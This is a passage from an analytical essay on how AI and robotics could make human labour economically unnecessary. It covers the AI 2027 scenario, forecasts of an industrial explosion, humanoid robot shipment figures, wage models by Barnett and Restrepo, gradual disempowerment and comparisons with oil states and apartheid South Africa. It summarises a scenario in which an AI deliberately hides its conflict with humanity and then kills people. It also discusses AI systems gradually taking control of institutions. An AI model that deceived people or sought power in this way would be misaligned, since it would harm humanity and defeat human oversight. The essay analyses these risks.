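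In 2028 Agent-5 becomes available to the public, and many people lose their jobs. The government, on Agent-5's advice, looks after them so well that they do not mind. The United States and China, which are in an arms race, both create special economic zones where AI plans the factories and ordinary regulations do not apply. Very high salaries and company shares draw many displaced workers to these zones. Through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, Agent-5 guides them in every detail of building the factories, which are far too advanced for the workers to have designed themselves. By the end of the year the factories make a million robots a month.

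The robots then build more factories and robots. By late 2029 people realise they are obsolete. A few industries still sell things to the robot economy, some managers pretend to manage, and most people live on a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly all people with biological weapons because they are in the way of its expansion.

The construction workers of 2028 are in some ways in a strong position, because the AI cannot yet build its factories without them and pays them very well. They never use this position against the AI because it appears helpful, disease and poverty are disappearing, and people who warn of a takeover look foolish. By the time anyone could be certain of the danger, refusing to work would no longer stop a takeover. Indispensable workers have to know they are in a conflict before they can bargain over it, and the AI in this story deliberately hides it.

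The story also gives reason to doubt Lee's hope that people would refuse to take orders from an earpiece. They might well accept if the pay were high enough and their old jobs were gone.

The speed of production in *AI 2027* is harder to believe. Denain and Rivière considered what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to soar. They concluded that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but that making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. In *AI 2027*, production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, two years earlier. The two estimates are not entirely comparable, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and the robots in *AI 2027* need not all be humanoids. Still, new factories take at least six to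 nine months to build even in China, and usually two years or more in the West.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors said their uncertainty was large. They thought AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the story, and they later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, with their median estimates somewhat later. They wrote the other ending to show how people might stay in control. Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, proposes replacing the race with roughly a decade of slower and more open development.

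### The Industrial Explosion: people first, then robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give a less dramatic account, without a villain, in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organisation Forethought. They ask how fast the physical economy could grow once AI can do all mental work. They expect this growth to happen in three stages, beginning with a large increase in human manual labour.

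In the first stage, people wear sensors or carry phones with cameras, and AI advises each of them as they work. It also reorganises factories and coordinates big projects. Office workers move into physical jobs because their mental work is no longer useful. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors. Individual workers become about twice as productive as they approach the level of the best workers today. Better organisation triples output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average. The move from offices to physical jobs doubles the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold increase, which they round down to about ten times today's physical output.

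This estimate is probably too high. Top firms are productive partly because they hire good workers, so the first two factors may partly overlap. Ten times the output would also take far more raw materials and equipment, and better-directed workers would still have to wait for deliveries. But even a gain of three or four times would be enormous, and it would require no advance in robotics.

Davidson and Hadshar are unsure what would happen to pay. Physical labour would be in great demand, which should raise wages, but millions of former office workers would be competing for the same jobs. Wages might also become more equal, because AI direction would make workers more interchangeable. *AI 2027* is more optimistic and describes very high salaries, but these last only until the robots take over.

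In the second stage, robots gradually replace the workers. People keep the jobs in which they have a strong *comparative advantage*, meaning those where robots are worst relative to people. Eventually robots are better than the best manual workers at everything. Davidson and Hadshar point out that people could choose not to automate all physical labour, but expect strong economic pressure to do so. Rival countries would also want the weapons that such an economy could produce.

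Once robots can make more robots without human help, growth no longer depends on the number of workers. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots could double in about a year at first, and faster as the technology improved. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reached a similar figure using data on American industry. In the third stage, very small machines build things at close to the physical speed limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which Davidson and Hadshar take as evidence that fairly complex machines might do the same.

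These scenarios give no dates for when people would stop being necessary, and they don't describe what happens to those people afterwards. The growth they describe could give everyone the comforts of today's very rich, or help AI to overthrow humanity sooner. Davidson and MacAskill returned to the subject in 2026 in *When will AI transform the physical world?* and still put AI-directed human labour first.

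That order matters more than the exact growth rate. A period of high demand for manual work could look like proof that AI creates jobs, even while the workers were building the machines that would replace them. Whether people could live on their wages after that is a separate question.

### Robots and office work in late 2026

By late 2026 companies were shipping humanoid robots in much larger numbers than a year earlier, though analysts disagreed about how many. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), while IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter (DIGITIMES, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body gave a much higher figure of more than 40,000 from China alone in the first half of 2026 (Liao, 2026). The counts probably differ in what they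 include as a humanoid robot or a shipment.

*AI 2027* might seem to require production of a million humanoids a month by the end of 2028. On Counterpoint's lower figures, production would have to double about every four months to reach that. Denain and Rivière found that it had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. They also found a likely bottleneck in precision *reducers*, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The whole world's supply would have been enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, although suppliers could expand.

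Most of these robots do not replace workers. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. According to Counterpoint figures reported by Yang (2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews, about 19 percent of the robots went to guide visitors or serve customers in shops, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing and logistics. Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore accounted for about 4,000 of the roughly 22,000 robots.

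Some of those 4,000 do real production work. The Chinese company AgiBot has put groups of robots on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts. A heavy-load robot from another company, Galbot, passed its acceptance test on a production line at the battery maker CATL in March 2026. A rival analysis by the firm Smart Analytics Global suggests a faster change, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70 percent of shipments in the first half of the year, up from about 50 percent, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. But "commercial" may cover many of the shop assistants and guides that Counterpoint lists separately.

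Lee told Cotra that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. The number has risen rapidly, with shipments in the first half of 2026 nearly four times those of a year earlier. But Lee also wanted to see robots that were cheap, easy to repair and able to take over a growing share of the workforce. A robot that dances at a theme park is poor evidence of that, so the figures should change his mind only a little. Cotra wanted to track how fast factories were making humanoids, and shipments are a fair guide to that. But she also wanted a graph of improvements in robot hands and a count of the people the AI industry still needed, which shipments do not measure.

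Companies also pay workers to wear cameras while they fold towels, wash dishes or sort parts, and engineers use the recordings to teach robots the same movements. A worker who does this well helps make the skill less scarce. A few online services let AI agents hire people for physical errands. One, RentAHuman, opened in early 2026, and at first far more people offered to work than agents hired. These services are tiny, but they already have the basic arrangement of the first stage in *The Industrial Explosion*, in which software decides what needs doing and a person does it.

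AI has moved much faster in office work. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems have produced proofs for long-standing open problems in mathematics. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results were easy and cheap to check.

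Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons for the gap. Companies have vast records of how people do computer work but few of how they handle objects, and an AI can practise writing code without breaking anything. The biggest difference is that a company can run millions of copies of a trained model, but would need years to build millions of robots even with a perfect design. If AI reaches expert level at the remaining office jobs while robots are still scarce, there will be a period when employers' best use for many people is physical work under AI direction. That period would last a few years at most under Cotra's forecasts, and a decade or longer under Lee's.

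## When human work no longer pays for human upkeep

If robots take over physical work too, the people whom AI once directed will have nothing to sell that a machine can't supply. Many writers on AI worry that nobody would then have a reason to provide for them. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Employers and governments provide for most people because they need those people's work.
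2. Machines will eventually do all of this work for less than it costs to keep a person alive.
3. Employers and governments will therefore stop providing for most people, unless something else makes them continue.

The conclusion is hard to reject as it stands, because "something else" could be almost anything, such as a vote, a shareholding or ordinary kindness. People disagree mostly about whether any of these would be enough.

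It also matters who would provide for people. In one version of the argument, a few people, such as the owners of AI companies or heads of government, still control the AI and decide how much to share. In the other, AI systems hold the power themselves, and billionaires depend on them as much as everyone else does.

### A job that doesn't buy food

Optimists often answer the second premise with comparative advantage, arguing that even if machines are better at everything, people will still be worth employing at whatever they do least badly. An example with invented numbers shows how much this guarantees. Suppose a person needs three meals a day, and a person and a machine can each do one of two jobs.

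| Output in a day | Reports written | Meals grown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 10 | 5 |
| Machine | 10,000 | 50 |

The machine gives up 200 reports for every meal it grows, while the person gives up only two, so the person should farm and the machine should write. If a meal trades for 100 reports, the person can grow five meals, eat three and trade the other two for 200 reports, which would have taken her 20 days to write. The machine's owner also gains, because growing two meals would have taken the machine twice as long as writing the 200 reports.

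This works out well for the person because she has somewhere to farm. Suppose she rents the plot, which yields five meals a day, and used to pay the landowner one of them. A company that wants to build a data center there now offers him 4.5 meals a day. She can match the offer and keep half a meal, or give up the plot and write reports for a tenth of a meal. Either way she has work and a comparative advantage, but she can't live on what she earns.

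Working horses were in a similar position once farmers had tractors. A horse could still pull a plough, but its work no longer paid for the land that grew its feed.

### Barnett's forecast

Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that human work in general could stop paying for human upkeep. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means technology that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work and any new jobs that appear later. He guesses that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive is 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

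He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output. With invented exponents, it might be:

Output = A × L^0.5 × K^0.3 × N^0.2

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of workers, K the capital (such as factories and railways), and N the land. The exponents add to 1, so doubling the workers, capital and land doubles output. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. With these exponents, that is half the average output per worker.

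Barnett counts AGI as additional workers. If machines make the workforce 100 times larger and nothing else changes, output rises tenfold, so output per worker and the wage both fall by 90 percent. If capital also grows 100-fold, output rises about 40-fold and the wage falls by 60 percent. To keep the wage where it was, either land would also have to grow 100-fold, or technology would have to make the same inputs about two and a half times as productive.

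Barnett thinks technology could well improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, because AI would also do research. Something similar happened after the Industrial Revolution, when invention began to outpace population growth and wages rose lastingly above subsistence for the first time in history. But he doubts this can go on forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, each additional machine worker lowers wages again, because land and energy remain scarce.

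Without such machines, the cost of human upkeep eventually stops wages from falling further. If wages stay below that cost, workers starve, labour becomes scarce and wages recover. Machine workers also have an upkeep cost, mainly energy, but it may be far lower than a human's. Wages could then fall to the machine's upkeep cost and stay there.

Barnett's case for counting AI as labour in this formula, instead of capital, depends on AGI replacing people in *all* work. Looms and trains also replaced workers, but wages still rose because people had to run the new machines and new industries needed staff. AGI would be different if it could also run the machines and fill the new jobs. If it can't quite do everything, the people who do the rest might be paid very well. The argument that wages must eventually fall seems fairly strong to me only if AGI can do all work. Even then, it doesn't show when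 wages would fall, so the 20-year figure is much more speculative than the argument itself.

### Higher wages and a vanishing share

The economist Pascual Restrepo is more hopeful about the level of wages but less hopeful about workers' place in the economy. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy and food or advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. *Supplementary* work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, does not. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People alone do some of the supplementary work, because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

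A worker's pay then depends on how much computing power her work saves. If the computing needed to do a nurse's job cost $50 an hour (an invented figure), no employer would pay a nurse more than that, however rich the economy became. Her wage would stop rising with the economy, but it would not fall to zero, because the computing power she saves has other uses. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Ten billion brains at the top of that range would perform 10^28, so almost all income would go to the owners of computers.

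Yet Restrepo also proves that, in his model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always withdraw into a "no-AGI zone" and produce things the old way. If they would produce more there than they add to the AGI economy, they would already have moved there in a competitive market, so they must be adding at least as much where they are.

The proof assumes that nothing is scarce except computing power and human skill. The farmer in the example was living in a kind of no-AGI zone until a company wanted her plot. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails when the zone has to compete for land or energy, though he expects AGI to make more of both available. He adds that wages and rents *together* would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But a great many people have no land and would receive no rent from it.

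Barnett and Restrepo therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. For the next few decades Restrepo's assumption looks more reasonable, since data centers occupy very little of the world's farmland, although they already use a lot of electricity. Barnett is concerned with a later time, when there are so many machines that land and energy run short.

A total can also hide large losses for particular workers. If computing power limits automation, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually. If know-how limits it, people with the last skill that machines lack earn a large premium, but lose it as soon as someone automates that skill. The high salaries of the construction workers in *AI 2027* would be such a premium.

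### Work that people want a person to do

Some jobs might last because customers care who does them. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, names the "relational sector", where human contact is part of what the customer is buying, as one thing that might stay scarce. Barnett also expects some people to keep preferring human workers, and some laws to protect those workers. He thinks people will be slow to trust AI with management and government, which should keep some jobs open for a while.

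Restrepo is sceptical about the human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. His example is persuasive for medicine, where the result matters most, but less so for a wedding singer or a football team.

Even if relational jobs such as teaching, singing and cutting hair last, they can only spread a community's outside income around, not replace it. In a village where everyone lived by doing these jobs for each other, somebody would still have to bring in money to buy food and energy from the automated economy outside. That person might own shares, receive a pension, or perform for customers who do.

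### Rich enough to support everyone

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that wages could collapse while most people became vastly better off, because people also receive income from other sources, such as investments. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that automates work, so they have a stake in this conclusion.

An automated economy could still produce enough to support people whose work no longer pays for their upkeep. If 100 families each need 1 unit of income a year and the economy produces 1,000 units (again, invented numbers), a 10 percent tax would support every family. If output doubled and prices stayed the same, 5 percent would be enough. Wolpe's migrant miner could live on a wage below the cost of his family's upkeep because the family also had a plot of land. Similarly, people in an automated economy could live on very low wages, or none, if they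 had dividends or a grant, but whether they would get them is a political question.

### Being needed by the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence economies and governments in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because economies and governments need them to function. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 percent of the economy, and consumers' spending about 70 percent, so companies mostly employ people to make things that people want.

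Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that depends on income tax gains from educated, healthy citizens. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse or overthrow him. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both pressures, because tax revenue would come from AI companies, and automated police and weapons would obey orders. Better surveillance could also let the government stop a protest before it began. This would threaten even the kind of power that unemployed South Africans had in the 1980s, which came from disruption rather than work.

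All of this can happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that lets AI make them faster, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Young people have less reason to learn a skill they expect a machine to take over, and as fewer people learn it, the machine becomes more necessary.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In *relative* disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little say over the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities in a very rich economy because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The farmer who lost her plot to a data center is a small example of absolute disempowerment.

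Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would only move the problem, because people who had lost their economic power would then rely entirely on the state. The government could also pressure them by threatening to stop the payments. The payments should therefore be designed carefully, but this risk is a weak reason not to make them, because people with neither wages nor payments would be even more vulnerable.

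*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection to gradual scenarios, which is that they assume AI will keep progressing even while the institutions around it weaken. Chip factories need power grids, courts and paying customers, so a serious breakdown might halt AI before it made people unnecessary. That would be a different kind of disaster, but the possibility makes a smooth slide into irrelevance less certain.

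### Oil states as a test

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. It argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. The first reason weakens where oil or minerals replace taxes. One of the paper's examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground, yet almost three quarters of its population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Economists call this pattern the *resource curse*. Drago and Laine expect AI to produce a stronger version because AI keeps improving, doesn't run out, and can also replace the people who guard and administer the state.

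Results vary widely among their own examples. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Neither government needed its people's taxes. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's largely to rulers' fear of revolt.

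Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring. A ruler who shares because he is afraid can stop when the fear passes, and they expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolt hopeless. Their argument about fear is weaker than their argument about surveillance and drones, because Oman's public services kept expanding for about forty years.

Some wealthy people worry about revolt. Robinson and Baker (2019) quote Johann Rupert, the billionaire owner of the jeweller Cartier, who told a business audience in 2015 that the thought of robots replacing workers and the poor rising up "keeps me awake at night". But an owner who fears revolt could pay for better guards instead of higher taxes.

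Norway did better than either autocracy. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and it put the revenue into a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research that countries which were already fairly democratic when they found oil avoided the damage that others suffered. If AI affects countries as oil does, the institutions a country has before the money arrives may matter more than any it tries to build afterwards.

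### Votes, shares and pensions

The first premise is too strong if it means that people receive support only while they are useful. In South Africa, fewer than a third of the population had jobs in mid-2026. The rest lived on relatives' wages, grants, savings or informal help. In richer countries, governments spend heavily on retired people, most of whom will never work again.

Defenders of the argument can reply that workers pay for all this. Workers agree to support children because the children will work one day, and they vote for pensions partly because they expect to grow old. But defenders who make this reply also concede that people can secure an income through votes and family ties long after employers have stopped needing them. No democracy, however, has tried to support nearly all of its adults from the profits of a few companies.

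Drago and Laine think a country that tried this could fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI. That might be a serious problem at first, but it should become less so as the economy grows and the cost of supporting a fixed number of people becomes a smaller share of it, unless machines have by then made land and food very expensive.

Ownership would give people a firmer claim than a grant, since a shareholder doesn't have to persuade a government every year. But it helps only people who have shares, and Drago and Laine warn that whoever owns capital when AI replaces labour could keep that advantage permanently, because nobody could work their way up any more. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. This is close to Ferguson's rightful share and has the same difficulty with borders. A public fund in the United States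 or China would do nothing for a family in Lesotho unless those countries chose to include people abroad.

Drago and Laine would rather keep ordinary people economically useful by giving each of them AI that works for them and that they control. But once machines can do everything, the income would come from the AI rather than the person's work, so their proposal is also a way of spreading ownership. It might still be a good one, because it would be harder for a government to take back millions of separate systems than to cancel a monthly payment.

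Property rights and voting rights both depend on someone enforcing them. Barnett, who is broadly optimistic, accepts that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that they could not then fall back on wages.

### If AI systems hold the power

All of these protections assume that people still run the courts, the police and the treasury. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could gain control of these institutions gradually, as managers and officials handed over more decisions than anyone could check. *AI 2027* describes a deliberate takeover instead. In both cases, what happened to people would depend on the AI systems' goals.

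Some people take comfort in how little AI systems would lose by leaving the Earth to humans. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and systems that had spread through the solar system could use the rest. On this view, a very slight concern for people would be enough, even if the systems didn't love or need them, and systems that learned from human writing might well have that much.

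The usual reply is that a low cost is not in itself a reason to support someone. A billionaire could support a stranger's family for life without noticing the expense, but very few strangers receive such an offer. Rations in the resettlement villages cost the South African government very little, yet children in Dimbaza still died of malnutrition. An AI with no concern for people at all would gain nothing by supporting them, even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources.

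Keeping people alive would also be more than a tiny burden at first. Until AI industry expands beyond the Earth, people would be using farmland, water and electricity that the AI could put to other uses. They might also try to shut the AI down or build a rival. The argument that this burden is tiny is therefore most convincing for AI systems that are already secure and in space, and people would have to survive until AI reached that point.

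Humans might not get much from AI systems that cared about them only slightly. People value chimpanzees and pay to protect them, but chimpanzees live mostly in whatever forest people haven't cleared. AI systems that cared about humans to the same degree might keep a small number of humans.

Throughout apartheid, South Africa's legal system gave white landowners courts and secure titles while stopping Black people from buying most of the country's land. This history casts doubt on another hope, that AI systems would respect human property because they would need property law to deal with each other.

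### The nearest comparison

No author appears to have compared this future with South Africa's homelands in any detail. ZNetwork's *The global meaning of Gaza* comes closest, presenting Gaza as a warning about what AI and automation could do to the world's poor. It argues that these technologies will greatly enlarge a "surplus humanity", too numerous to be useful even as a reserve of labour, and that governments will contain these people by force and may eventually exterminate them. Gaza is its main example because Palestinians there stopped supplying cheap labour to Israel when the blockade began.

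The example supports only part of the argument, because a political decision to impose a blockade, rather than machines, ended the workers' usefulness to Israeli employers. Many of South Africa's removals raise the same difficulty, since the government sent people away while employers still wanted their labour.
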